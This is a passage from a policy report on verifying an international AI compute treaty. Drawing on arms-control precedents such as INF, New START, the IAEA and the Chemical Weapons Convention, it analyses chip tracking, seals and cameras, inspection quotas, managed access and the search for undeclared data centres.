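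A warehouse could claim that it has just shipped out the chips that inspectors ask to see. Baker proposes requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. He would also allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips, and would limit the time spent on journeys between them. If the holding period were 30 days and the journey limit three days, a server could spend at most three days in every 33 in transit, or 9% of its time. An operator that regularly reported a quarter of its servers in transit would be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons.

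### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept inspectors permanently at each other's factories to check that neither was still shipping them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

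The inspectors stayed outside the factories. Baker explains that anything large enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a few designated gates, and that the host had to announce each departure in advance. Inspectors looked at these loads, measured or weighed them, and X-rayed them when necessary. A fence with sensors, or cameras with motion detectors and lights, covered the rest of the perimeter. The rules banned open underground passages, required notice of incoming helicopters and cranes except in emergencies, and gave the inspectors their own power supply.

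This arrangement would suit a secretive data-centre operator, because inspectors at the gates need not see the halls. But an H100 is much smaller than a missile, and without its heat sink it fits in a rucksack. Someone could carry out sixteen, enough to break Scher and colleagues' limit, in a few bags over a week. So guards would have to search people and bags as well as lorries, every day and at every exit.

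Resident inspection also requires a large staff. Watching one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave, so a team of thirty can cover about six posts. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, and putting thirty inspectors at each would require about 10,000 to 40,000 people. The total could be lower, because many of those buildings hold few AI chips and Scher and colleagues propose moving chips into fewer facilities, but most sites would probably still have to rely on equipment between visits.

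Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. They propose continuous monitoring as the main layer for an AI treaty, with site visits when something looks wrong. However, the data they would use, such as power-grid figures, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, are too coarse to show that three servers have left a building. Inspectors need equipment on the racks and doors to detect that.

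### Seals, cameras and exits, step by step

Nuclear inspectors use the term continuity of knowledge for assurance that nothing has changed since their last count. If seals or cameras show that nobody has touched an item, its old record is still good, and the inspectors can visit less often. At the example site, the procedure could work like this:

1. Inspectors count and test every server. Seals and cameras can only preserve what this first check established, so a replica that passes it will stay on the books.
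2. They put a numbered seal on the front and rear doors of each rack. The IAEA gives its seals features that are hard to copy, so that a host can't break one and fit a duplicate.
3. They install their own cameras, aimed at the racks, in housings that show any tampering. Each camera signs its pictures so that the host can't replace them later.
4. They find every exit, seal the ones that nobody needs, and post guards or cameras at the rest.
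5. The host announces anything due to leave, and inspectors compare it with the declaration. They also check what comes in, because a host could bring in empty shells to replace servers that it plans to remove.
6. On the next visit, they examine the seals, compare the footage with the repair log, and recount a sample of servers.

The site's 640 racks would need 1,280 seals. If a pair of inspectors takes two minutes to examine each one, five pairs can check them all in about a day, compared with eleven days for a full count. They should also check whether the side panels can be unscrewed, since that would let someone remove hardware without opening the door.

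Reviewing the footage is harder. If the racks stand in 32 rows of 20, with two cameras to a row, the 64 cameras would record about 560,000 hours a year, so software would have to pick out the moments when someone opens a rack. Inspectors would then look for openings missing from the repair log. The host may object to the cameras altogether, because they could record more than its inventory.

### A building where something breaks every day

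Seals work best in a nuclear store, where staff may leave a container alone for years. Data-centre staff have to open racks to repair them, and every repair breaks a seal. How much this matters depends on how often equipment fails, which is very uncertain, as the figures from other fleets showed.

If the example site replaced accelerators at the same rate as the Delta supercomputer, it would replace about 92 a year. If the failures were spread at random, staff would have to open about 86 of the 640 racks, some more than once. After a year, inspectors would have to recount only the 344 servers in those racks, which ten people could do in a day and a half. But if faults occurred at the rate Meta reported and each one needed a repair, staff would make about 1,840 repairs a year, and only about 36 racks would still have their original seals. Inspectors would then have to recount some 2,400 servers,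 nearly the whole site.

The second estimate is probably too pessimistic, since few of those faults ruin a chip. But neither estimate includes fans, disks, cables or power supplies, which also break.

Electronic seals that record the time of each opening would let inspectors check every opening against the repair log. The operator could also save non-urgent repairs for a weekly session that an inspector attends. At the end, the inspector would record the serial numbers of the parts installed and removed, then reseal the racks. The operator would lose some computing time while waiting for repairs, but inspectors would not have to recount those racks at the next visit.

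The operator should store the failed accelerators it keeps for inspectors in a sealed cage, because a technician could otherwise carry a working H100 out of the building by claiming it had failed.

### Two routes to tracking every chip

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe two approaches in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In both, inspectors first establish where each chip is and then keep track of it.

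The first route relies mostly on people. States report their data centres and chips to a registry and update it when a chip changes hands. Inspectors check a random sample and, where occasional visits would be too slow to catch a move, add cameras and joint control of the exits. Scher and Thiergart think that a registry and physical counts could be ready in under a year, and jointly monitored exits in under two. They expect data centres' existing fences and cameras to be good enough, provided both sides can monitor them. The difficulty is political, because states have to let foreign inspectors in.

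In the second route, the chips report their own location, for example through the signal delays described earlier. Inspectors would not need regular access, and the host might reveal only the general area where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years. The weak point is again the secret key inside each chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the work notes that security on current chips is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

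Inspectors could also use the second route for older chips if they fitted each one with a tamper-proof enclosure containing a small secure processor. The processor would report the chip's location, and the enclosure would destroy the chip if someone broke in. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year. Inspectors would need physical access to every chip at least once, and each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the device.

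They recommend pursuing both routes. Both depend on control of the supply chain, because inspectors would miss a chip that never entered the registry, and a factory could leave out the location mechanism. If the limit were as low as 16 chips, inspectors would need the first route, because location reports are too coarse to reveal a move across town.

### Video, guided tours and chips by courier

An inspectorate that cannot visit a site often could check it remotely. Avellar and Grunewald compare three remote methods against an ordinary visit.

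| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | high | invasive | established |
| Video from fixed cameras | medium | relatively invasive, for setup only | relatively established |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | medium | relatively invasive | relatively established |
| Random requests to send in chips | high | relatively invasive | novel |

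A "high" rating means that a method is hard to evade, whether by a state-linked organisation, a company hiding behind shell firms, or a broker set up to resell chips. A sophisticated cheat could evade a method rated "medium". The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own untested judgements. They also concern export controls, where the host government may be neutral or even helpful, whereas under a treaty the government itself might be cheating.

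Fixed cameras have a record in arms control. The IAEA uses them at nuclear sites, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a host could now replace a live feed with synthetic video of a compliant data centre, generated in real time. They propose several safeguards:

- the auditor controls the video connection and encrypts it from end to end;
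- each camera holds a cryptographic certificate that shows which device recorded the footage;
- each camera is in view of at least one other, so that anyone who tampers with it is filmed;
- staff have to carry out unscripted requests during the session;
- laser scanners monitor the space around the racks and detect movement independently of the cameras.

The certificate shows which camera took a picture, but a host could still put a screen in front of the lens. A laser scanner would probably expose the screen, because it measures distance and a screen is flat. Suitable cameras may be hard to buy. Avellar and Grunewald found that the IAEA's cameras aren't commercially available, and they could not confirm that the best ordinary camera they identified records the time and location with its footage.

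During a directed walkthrough, the auditor might ask staff to show a particular rack, open a server, or hold a code she has just made up in front of the camera. The code rules out an old recording, but a good enough video generator could add it to a synthetic scene. Video would not have exposed the Super Micro replicas unless the auditor had asked someone to open one or switch it on.

When an owner has to send randomly chosen chips to an embassy, Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier so that the owner can't easily send a chip from somewhere else. They would also train embassy staff to spot swapped labels and replicas. They suggest starting in a few places with a high smuggling risk, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

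Meeting the deadline of 24 to 48 hours is good evidence that a chip was in the right country, which is what export officials want to know. It is less useful to a treaty inspectorate, because a chip from a secret hall 10 kilometres from the declared site would also arrive on time. The "high" rating therefore doesn't apply to a treaty under which inspectors have to establish which building a chip is in.

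Avellar and Grunewald also expect returns to add little to the chip replacements that data centres already make, and they propose lending owners substitutes in the meantime. Returns may add little when a few requests are spread over many owners, but at the example site, noticing 1,024 missing chips would take 59 returns, about two-thirds of a normal year's replacements. Noticing 16 missing chips would take 3,496 returns, or 38 years' worth of replacements.

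### After a broken seal or a camera gap

Equipment fails for innocent reasons. If each of the 64 cameras failed once every two years, the site would have 32 gaps a year, and inspectors could not treat each one as a breach. Their response should depend on which other safeguards were working at the time.

Suppose seals, cameras and exit checks each detect nine thefts out of ten and fail independently. A thief then has a one in 1,000 chance of going undetected, rising to one in 100 if the cameras are off and one in ten if the exits are also unchecked. A power cut could disable the cameras, electronic seals and exit sensors together, which is a good reason to give the equipment its own power supply, as the INF inspectors did.

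A treaty could link the response to what the inspectors no longer know:

| What inspectors find | What is in doubt | Response at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| One broken rack seal, cameras and exits working | four servers | check those four, in under an hour |
| A row's cameras off for a night, some of its seals broken | up to 80 servers | recount the row, in about three hours |
| Exits unwatched for a night, racks still sealed | spares and anything else outside the racks | examine every seal and recount the spares, in one or two days |
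| Cameras and exit checks off together, many seals broken | the whole site | full recount, in eleven days |
| A counterfeit seal | every rack with the same type of seal | full recount, with new seals |

These times assume ten inspectors who only check serial numbers. If someone could have swapped a server for a replica during the gap, the inspectors would also need to open or test the machines in doubt. Dividing the site into small areas, each with its own seals and cameras, shortens the recount after most failures, because a fault in one row then requires three hours of counting instead of eleven days.

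Even if nothing breaks, the inspectorate needs a schedule for full recounts. The IAEA plans the frequency of its checks partly around how quickly a state could turn stolen material into weapon components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. For AI chips, the equivalent is the time stolen servers would need to complete a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At half their peak speed, 128 servers would reach that limit in 23 days, 40 servers in 73 days, and three servers in about 2.7 years.

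An annual recount would therefore catch the theft of three servers well before they could finish a banned run. But an operator who took 40 servers the day after a count, and got past the seals and cameras, would have time for five such runs before the next count. Smaller training runs are harder to catch, since three servers could pass 10²² operations, the level that requires approval, in about ten days. A full count takes longer than that, so inspectors would have to rely on seals and cameras that raise an alarm at once.

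## What access limits leave unverified

Inspectors can seal racks, install cameras and count servers only where the host lets them in. No government is likely to open every room, machine and cable to foreigners, so any treaty will limit what inspectors may see and do. Each limit leaves part of the declaration unchecked, although inspectors can sometimes get much of the missing information another way.

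### Why hosts limit access

A large data centre may run work for a bank, a hospital and an intelligence agency in the same hall. The agency will not want foreign inspectors near its machines, and the operator has usually promised to keep its other customers' data private. The operator also has trade secrets, such as how it connects thousands of chips for a training run. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) adds that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

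Hosts may also fear sabotage. An inspector could damage a server or leave malicious software on it when she unplugs it and connects her own laptop, as the best benchmark requires. Baker expects chip users to object over both spying and sabotage, but he notes that governments have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

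### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons mainly because they fear what monitoring would reveal. In their account, monitoring must reveal enough to deter the host from cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides can't reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

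The minimum depends on what a cheat could gain and lose. Suppose that a secret build-up costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period. Success brings the host a gain of G. If it fails, inspectors notice the attempt with probability τ. Either success or detection ends the deal, which costs the host benefits worth up to S. If we ignore the lower value of future benefits, the host will comply when

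(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 20, k = 1 and G = 100, inspectors need at least a 39% chance of noticing an attempt in each period. If G, the gain from cheating, doubles to 200, they need a 94% chance. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that holding a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because cheating would change the balance of power less. By the same reasoning, a treaty that allowed 10,000 H100s should need less access than one that allowed sixteen.

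The most access a state will accept depends on what else inspectors would see. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also managed his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so anything inspectors learned about these places could have helped a coup. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

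AI inspectors who are refused entry to a room could wrongly conclude that it contains undeclared chips. A treaty can treat the refusal as a breach, but the refusal does not establish what is in the room.

A state may even want to hide how little it has. In the early 1930s Britain opposed arms inspections partly because its stocks had run low, and the head of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". A government whose rivals overestimate its computing power would have the same reason to avoid an accurate count.

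Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the interwar arms talks and the Cold War. The cases support the theory, but three cases can't show how often the trade-off decides a negotiation. They also suggest that the trade-off is worst for things that, like AI chips, are small, look like civilian goods and share a building with other secrets.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the related difficulty states face in limiting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Daley draws on its comparison of missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI clusters in between because they are big industrial installations, but the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work.

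### Separating the evidence from the secret

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that a treaty should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else the inspectors might learn. He calls this "filterability". The host should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest.

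To count hardware, inspectors need each server's serial number and position, and some proof that the machine is genuine, but they don't need to know whose work it is doing. Even simple records can reveal more over time, though. A repair log shows how reliable the host's chips are, and a series of daily attestations may show when a laboratory runs its experiments. A rival could store these records and analyse them years later with better software.

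Daley worries that this will set off a cycle. The host fears what its data might reveal, so it provides less. The inspectors then become less certain and ask for more access, which increases the host's fear. Better analytical tools help inspectors spy as well as detect cheating, so improved monitoring can make agreement harder. No AI negotiation has gone far enough to test this argument, and no one has shown that filterability is achievable against a hostile state. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but calls the wider goal conjecture.

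One modest step would be to keep the declarations confidential. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews 24 tools the nuclear agency uses and proposes an AI equivalent of its itemised inventory lists, a "Hardware Inventory Report" that operators would send privately to a central authority. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no existing authority could compel operators to report.

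### What each limit leaves open

Managed access is the arms control term for inspection under agreed restrictions. The table lists the restrictions a host is most likely to ask for at a data centre.

| Limit | What inspectors can no longer verify | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A quota of visits | that the sites they don't visit match their declarations | random choice of site, with every inventory filed beforehand |
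| Long notice | that the building held the same hardware before the notice | inspectors at the exits from the hour of the notice |
| A closed room | anything about the hardware inside | the host brings out the servers that inspectors choose |
| Covered equipment | the model and condition of whatever is under the cover | covers that leave the serial number and the number of items visible |
| No opening of servers | that a casing holds eight genuine accelerators | a benchmark on the isolated server, with a power meter |
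| No powered tests | that the chips work | moving chosen servers to a test room that both sides control |
| No network data | what the chips are computing, and with which other machines | tracing the cables by hand, and metering the power |
| Escorts at all times | that the host did not steer inspectors away from something | inspectors choose the route and the servers, and escorts follow |
| No photographs | what inspectors saw, if the host later disputes it | the host takes the pictures and both sides sign them |

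Some of these limits do little harm on their own. Inspectors can expose a fake server by opening it or by running a benchmark on it, so a ban on one still leaves the other. If the host forbids both, they can check only the label, the weight and the outside of the casing. Replicas like those in the Super Micro case, with weight added, could pass all three checks. Negotiators should therefore consider the limits together, even if each sounds reasonable by itself.

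The ban on network data matters most for a treaty that limits training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run, but not enough to see which tasks the chips perform. That would suit most hosts, but the methods that might achieve it are still experimental.

Rules for photographs are easier to agree on. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could ask the host's escorts to photograph a disputed object with an instant camera, and each side kept a print. At a data centre, the photograph might show only a serial number and a rack position.

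### Visit quotas: eighteen a year, and three or seven

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year: ten "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" visits to places that held only non-deployed ones, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. On a Type One visit, inspectors picked a single missile and counted its warheads. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) notes that these visits came at short notice.

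Ten visits could cover at most ten of the 700 missiles and bombers that each side could deploy. If a side had secretly overloaded 70 of 700 missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it had overloaded only one, the chance would have been 1.4%. That risk was tolerable because a single overloaded missile would hardly have changed the balance of power. Satellites, identifying numbers and advance notices also filled some of the gaps. For example, Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory.

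An AI treaty with a strict limit could not rely on so few visits. Suppose a state has 100 declared sites like the example and the treaty allows 18 full counts a year, which would take a team of ten 198 working days. If the state takes three servers from one site, inspectors have an 18% chance of visiting that site during the year, compared with a 45% chance of visiting at least one affected site if it takes one server from each of three. A quota therefore gives a state that wants to divert servers a reason to take them all from one site.

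The host also knows when the quota has run out. If the eighteenth and final visit ends in September, the host has three months in which no inspectors can come. The inspectorate should keep one or two visits in reserve until December, and the treaty could let it carry unused visits over to the next year.

A dispute over inspection quotas can prevent a treaty. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government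 could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

Inspectors could at least have used seismometer readings to choose where to go. Visiting the sites of the three most suspicious tremors might have been more useful than making seven random visits. If one of 100 data centres were falsely declared and there were no such signal, three random visits would have a 3% chance of reaching it and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors with a small quota under an AI treaty would need another way to choose sites, such as looking for gaps in the trade records.

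### When a host stops the visits

The right to inspect does not guarantee that inspections happen. New START gave each side the right to 18 inspection visits a year. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not allow US inspections of its nuclear sites at such a time. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

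There was still no replacement in October 2026 (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). The Russian, Chinese and American leaders agreed in Shenzhen the following month that nuclear risks need to be reduced, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026), but such a statement does not give anyone the right to visit a missile base.

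When visits to missile bases stop, satellites can still track silos and submarines, but they can't detect whether a server has left its rack. A compute treaty should therefore specify in advance what happens if inspections lapse, for example by allowing the other side to suspend its own obligations after a fixed number of weeks.

### Notice periods and challenge inspections

The best-known rules for challenge inspections are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. They let one state demand an inspection of any site in another, declared or not. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. After they arrive, the host has up to 12 hours to begin recording the vehicles that leave the site and up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the perimeter.

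These times are long enough to remove many servers. At half an hour per server, one crew could take out 48 in the first 24 hours, before the host has to record any vehicles, and 240 by the time the inspectors got inside. The convention also exempts people and private cars leaving the site from inspection, so it would not stop someone from carrying chips out in a bag.

The nuclear Additional Protocol sometimes allows inspectors to give only two hours' notice. Even that would give one crew time to remove or return four servers, which is enough to hide a breach of a 16-chip limit.

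An honest host needs some time to move customers' work off the machines and cover sensitive equipment. This can happen after inspectors reach the gates, so a treaty could set two deadlines, with inspectors at every exit within an hour or two and inside the halls a day later.

Both agreements also show how to write rules for managed access. Under the chemical convention, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it may limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Additional Protocol lets a host protect commercial secrets only if the IAEA can still get credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. An AI treaty should require the host to help find a substitute for any access it refuses,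 as both agreements do.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would require openly accusing another government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that such inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They suggest automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the monitoring data would start an inspection without an accusation. Such a trigger could work for a sudden rise in a site's electricity use, but not for the theft of three servers.

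Another remedy is to let the inspectorate itself request access routinely. Baker finds that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under Additional Protocols, where doing so is politically easier.

### A closed room with 256 servers

Suppose the operator of the example site closes one room to inspectors because it does intelligence work there. The room holds 64 racks with 256 servers, 10% of the site's total. Inspectors count the other 2,304 servers and find them all in place.

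The inspectors have verified 2,304 servers and know nothing about the other 256, which are in the closed room and should contain 2,048 accelerators. That is 128 times the number that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Verifying 90% of the servers does not show that the declaration is probably true, because the host decides what goes into the closed room. If 128 false servers were scattered at random through the building, a sample of 58 from the open halls would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the host puts all 128 in the closed room, neither that sample nor a full count of the open halls can find any.

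Inspectors can still put an upper bound on how much hardware the room could run. If its power supply can deliver at most 2.6 megawatts, the room can run 256 H100 servers at full load, or about 182 servers with the newer B200 chips. The B200s would provide about 3,300 H100-equivalents. The treaty could count the room at that maximum, so keeping its contents secret could use up more of the host's allowance than the actual hardware would.

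New START had a similar rule. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Both sides normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the negotiators agreed on a number instead.

Counting the room at its maximum protects against extra hardware inside it but not against missing hardware, and the host may have closed the room because the servers are somewhere else. To test for that, inspectors can choose serial numbers at random and have the host remove the storage drives from those servers and bring them to a neutral room. For a 95% chance of finding at least one server missing, inspectors would need to request 52 of the 256 if 13 were missing, or 199 if two were missing. At an hour per server, five pairs of inspectors could check 199 in five days.

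Inspectors should keep every server outside until the whole test is over. Otherwise the host could take one genuine machine back in, relabel it with another serial number and bring it out again. Inspectors also have to guard the door so that nobody can bring in borrowed servers from the open halls.

### Who should inspect

A host may accept some inspectors more readily than others. Andersson Sundén and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: the parties inspect each other, the treaty creates a new inspectorate, or the parties use an existing one. In their data on past arms control treaties, 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors. International bodies supplied the inspectors for 4.9% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties and 47.4% of those in multilateral treaties.

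By that precedent, under a treaty between only the United States and China, each country's inspectors would visit the other's sites. Two governments can arrange this between themselves, but dozens would find it hard to coordinate. An international body is also harder to accuse of political bias. However, the figures only show which model states chose, so they can't establish which one detected more violations.

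In theory, a neutral inspectorate removes the trade-off between transparency and security, because it could see everything and tell the other side only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman say a state might not trust it, because the inspectorate might be biased and keep quiet about the other side's cheating, or the other side might place spies in it. The United States reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s.

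Recruitment is another weakness. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could count and test servers with ordinary data-centre technicians. It would have more trouble recruiting people who can tell whether a training log is false, and AI companies could easily hire them away.

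### Instruments that answer only yes or no

Inspectors learn less if an instrument takes the measurement and reports only the result. The INF negotiators used this idea. The United States had first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round of talks, it proposed a sensor at the gate of a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty became possible because of this narrower approach and because Moscow changed its mind about the military risks.

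The equivalent for a data centre would be a sealed box that a technician connects to an isolated server. It would read the serial number, challenge each chip for a signature, run a benchmark and compare the results with the declaration. Then it would show a green or red light. Nobody has built such a box for a treaty, but the separate tests already exist.

Each side would worry that the other had rigged the box. The host might suspect a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors might suspect that the light always turns green. To reduce both fears, the two sides could build 20 identical boxes together, and each could choose nine to take apart. If someone had altered one of the 20, it would have a 10% chance of being among the two left. Taking apart an altered box would expose the change only if the laboratory recognised it.

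Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a secret if inspectors can ask enough questions. Suppose a host will not say how many servers a room holds, but lets inspectors use an instrument that shows whether the number is above a given value. Inspectors can halve the range with each question, so twelve answers identify the exact number among 4,096 possibilities. The treaty has to fix the questions and how often inspectors may ask them. Daley also recommends testing how much an instrument reveals when someone repeats the questions and combines the answers with other data.

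Inspectors also can't tell from a red light why the box rejected a server. If the box wrongly rejects one genuine server in a thousand, it will reject two or three at the example site, as many as a strict treaty requires inspectors to find. The host would then have to open those machines to prove they are genuine, which is the access it wanted to avoid.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, apply the same principle to what the chips compute. They propose special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that could check sensitive records without disclosing them. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they think such a scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. But each side would have the same suspicions about the jointly verified data centre as about the box.

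### Separate sites for secret work

A host could also move its secret work out of the buildings that inspectors visit. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors closely monitored civilian sites such as reactors and centrifuge plants, but the deal did not provide for monitoring at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran would probably have refused a deal that included them.

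New START kept missile defence sites off limits in a different way, by banning both sides from converting interceptor silos into silos for long-range missiles, or the reverse. Without that ban, Russian inspectors could have asked to check American interceptor silos for long-range missiles. A compute treaty could similarly ban accelerators from certain military buildings and exempt those buildings from inspection.

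The rule works less well for chips. Satellites may detect the construction needed to convert a silo, but two technicians can roll a rack of servers into an exempt building in a few minutes. The inspectorate would need to watch the doors, or at least meter the electricity, and a military host may refuse both.

Separation also costs money, since a cloud company with both civilian and military customers would have to run two sets of machines. And an exempt site has the same weakness as the closed room, on a larger scale. If a state may keep 10% of its accelerators where inspectors cannot count them, it can declare any number for that site, and inspections elsewhere will not show whether the number is true.

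## Finding hardware that was never declared

The sampling formulas cover only servers on the host's list, so even inspecting every one of them can't show that the list is complete. Inspectors could open all 2,560 declared servers at the example site, find nothing wrong, and still have no chance of finding another 300 that the operator keeps across town.

There are far too many buildings for inspectors to find those 300 by searching at random, so most of the work is narrowing the list before any visit. If one of 10,000 possible buildings held the hidden servers, eighteen random visits a year would have a 0.18% chance of including it. If other evidence cut the list to 20 buildings, the same eighteen visits would have a 90% chance.

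### Hidden hardware inside a declared site

Inspectors should start with the buildings they can already enter. A hidden hall of 300 servers would need 75 racks and, with space to walk between them, perhaps 190 square metres. In a building 60 metres long, that is a strip about three metres wide. Inspectors who measure the inside and outside with a laser rangefinder, then compare both with the plans, should notice the missing strip. They need to repeat the measurements every few years, because the host can put up a new wall after the first inspection.

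Three undeclared servers would fit in one cabinet in a battery room, where measuring the walls would not reveal them. But they would need about 30 kilowatts to run at full power, so inspectors can look for heavy cables that don't lead to a declared rack or other known equipment.

Boxed servers draw no power, so inspectors have to search storage areas by hand. They should choose boxes at random from everything in storage, including boxes that supposedly hold furniture or cables. Weighing pallets would help find whole servers, but sixteen loose accelerators could be in almost any box.

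A host can also hide accelerators in machines that it declares as ordinary servers. One version of the H100 is well suited to this because it plugs into a standard expansion slot. Suppose an operator has 5,000 ordinary servers and hides one of these cards in each of sixteen. Inspectors would have to open about 850 servers for a 95% chance of finding a card. If the operator instead puts eight cards in each of two servers, inspectors would have to open nearly 3,900. Scher and colleagues' proposal to keep ordinary servers out of buildings with AI chips would avoid most of this work.

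### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its research reactors and their fuel. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the declared fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors did not go into those buildings because routine inspections covered only declared material.

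The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi engineer who defected described the work to American officials. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq also admitted to a 1990 crash plan to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel.

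In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires states to describe every building on a nuclear site. A compute treaty needs the same rule, or a host could leave a building off its list. The protocol also extended inspectors' use of environmental samples. Enrichment sheds uranium particles that an inspector can pick up on a cloth, sometimes years later. Servers leave no such trace, so inspectors who arrive after the host has moved the hardware may find only an empty room with a large power supply.

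### How small a data centre satellites can find

Large data centres are easy to recognise from above. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and uses older images to follow construction from the first land clearing. Building permits often supply the exact address. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about three million. It looked only for large sites with a public record, so a determined search could find more. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing.

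Cooling equipment is the best clue for smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten work out how it changes with the size of the site. The last two columns of the table give the time a site would need, at half the H100's peak 16-bit speed, to reach the lowest and highest proposed thresholds for banning training runs.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
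|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | substation, generators, large cooling plant | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2.3 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 months | 640 years |

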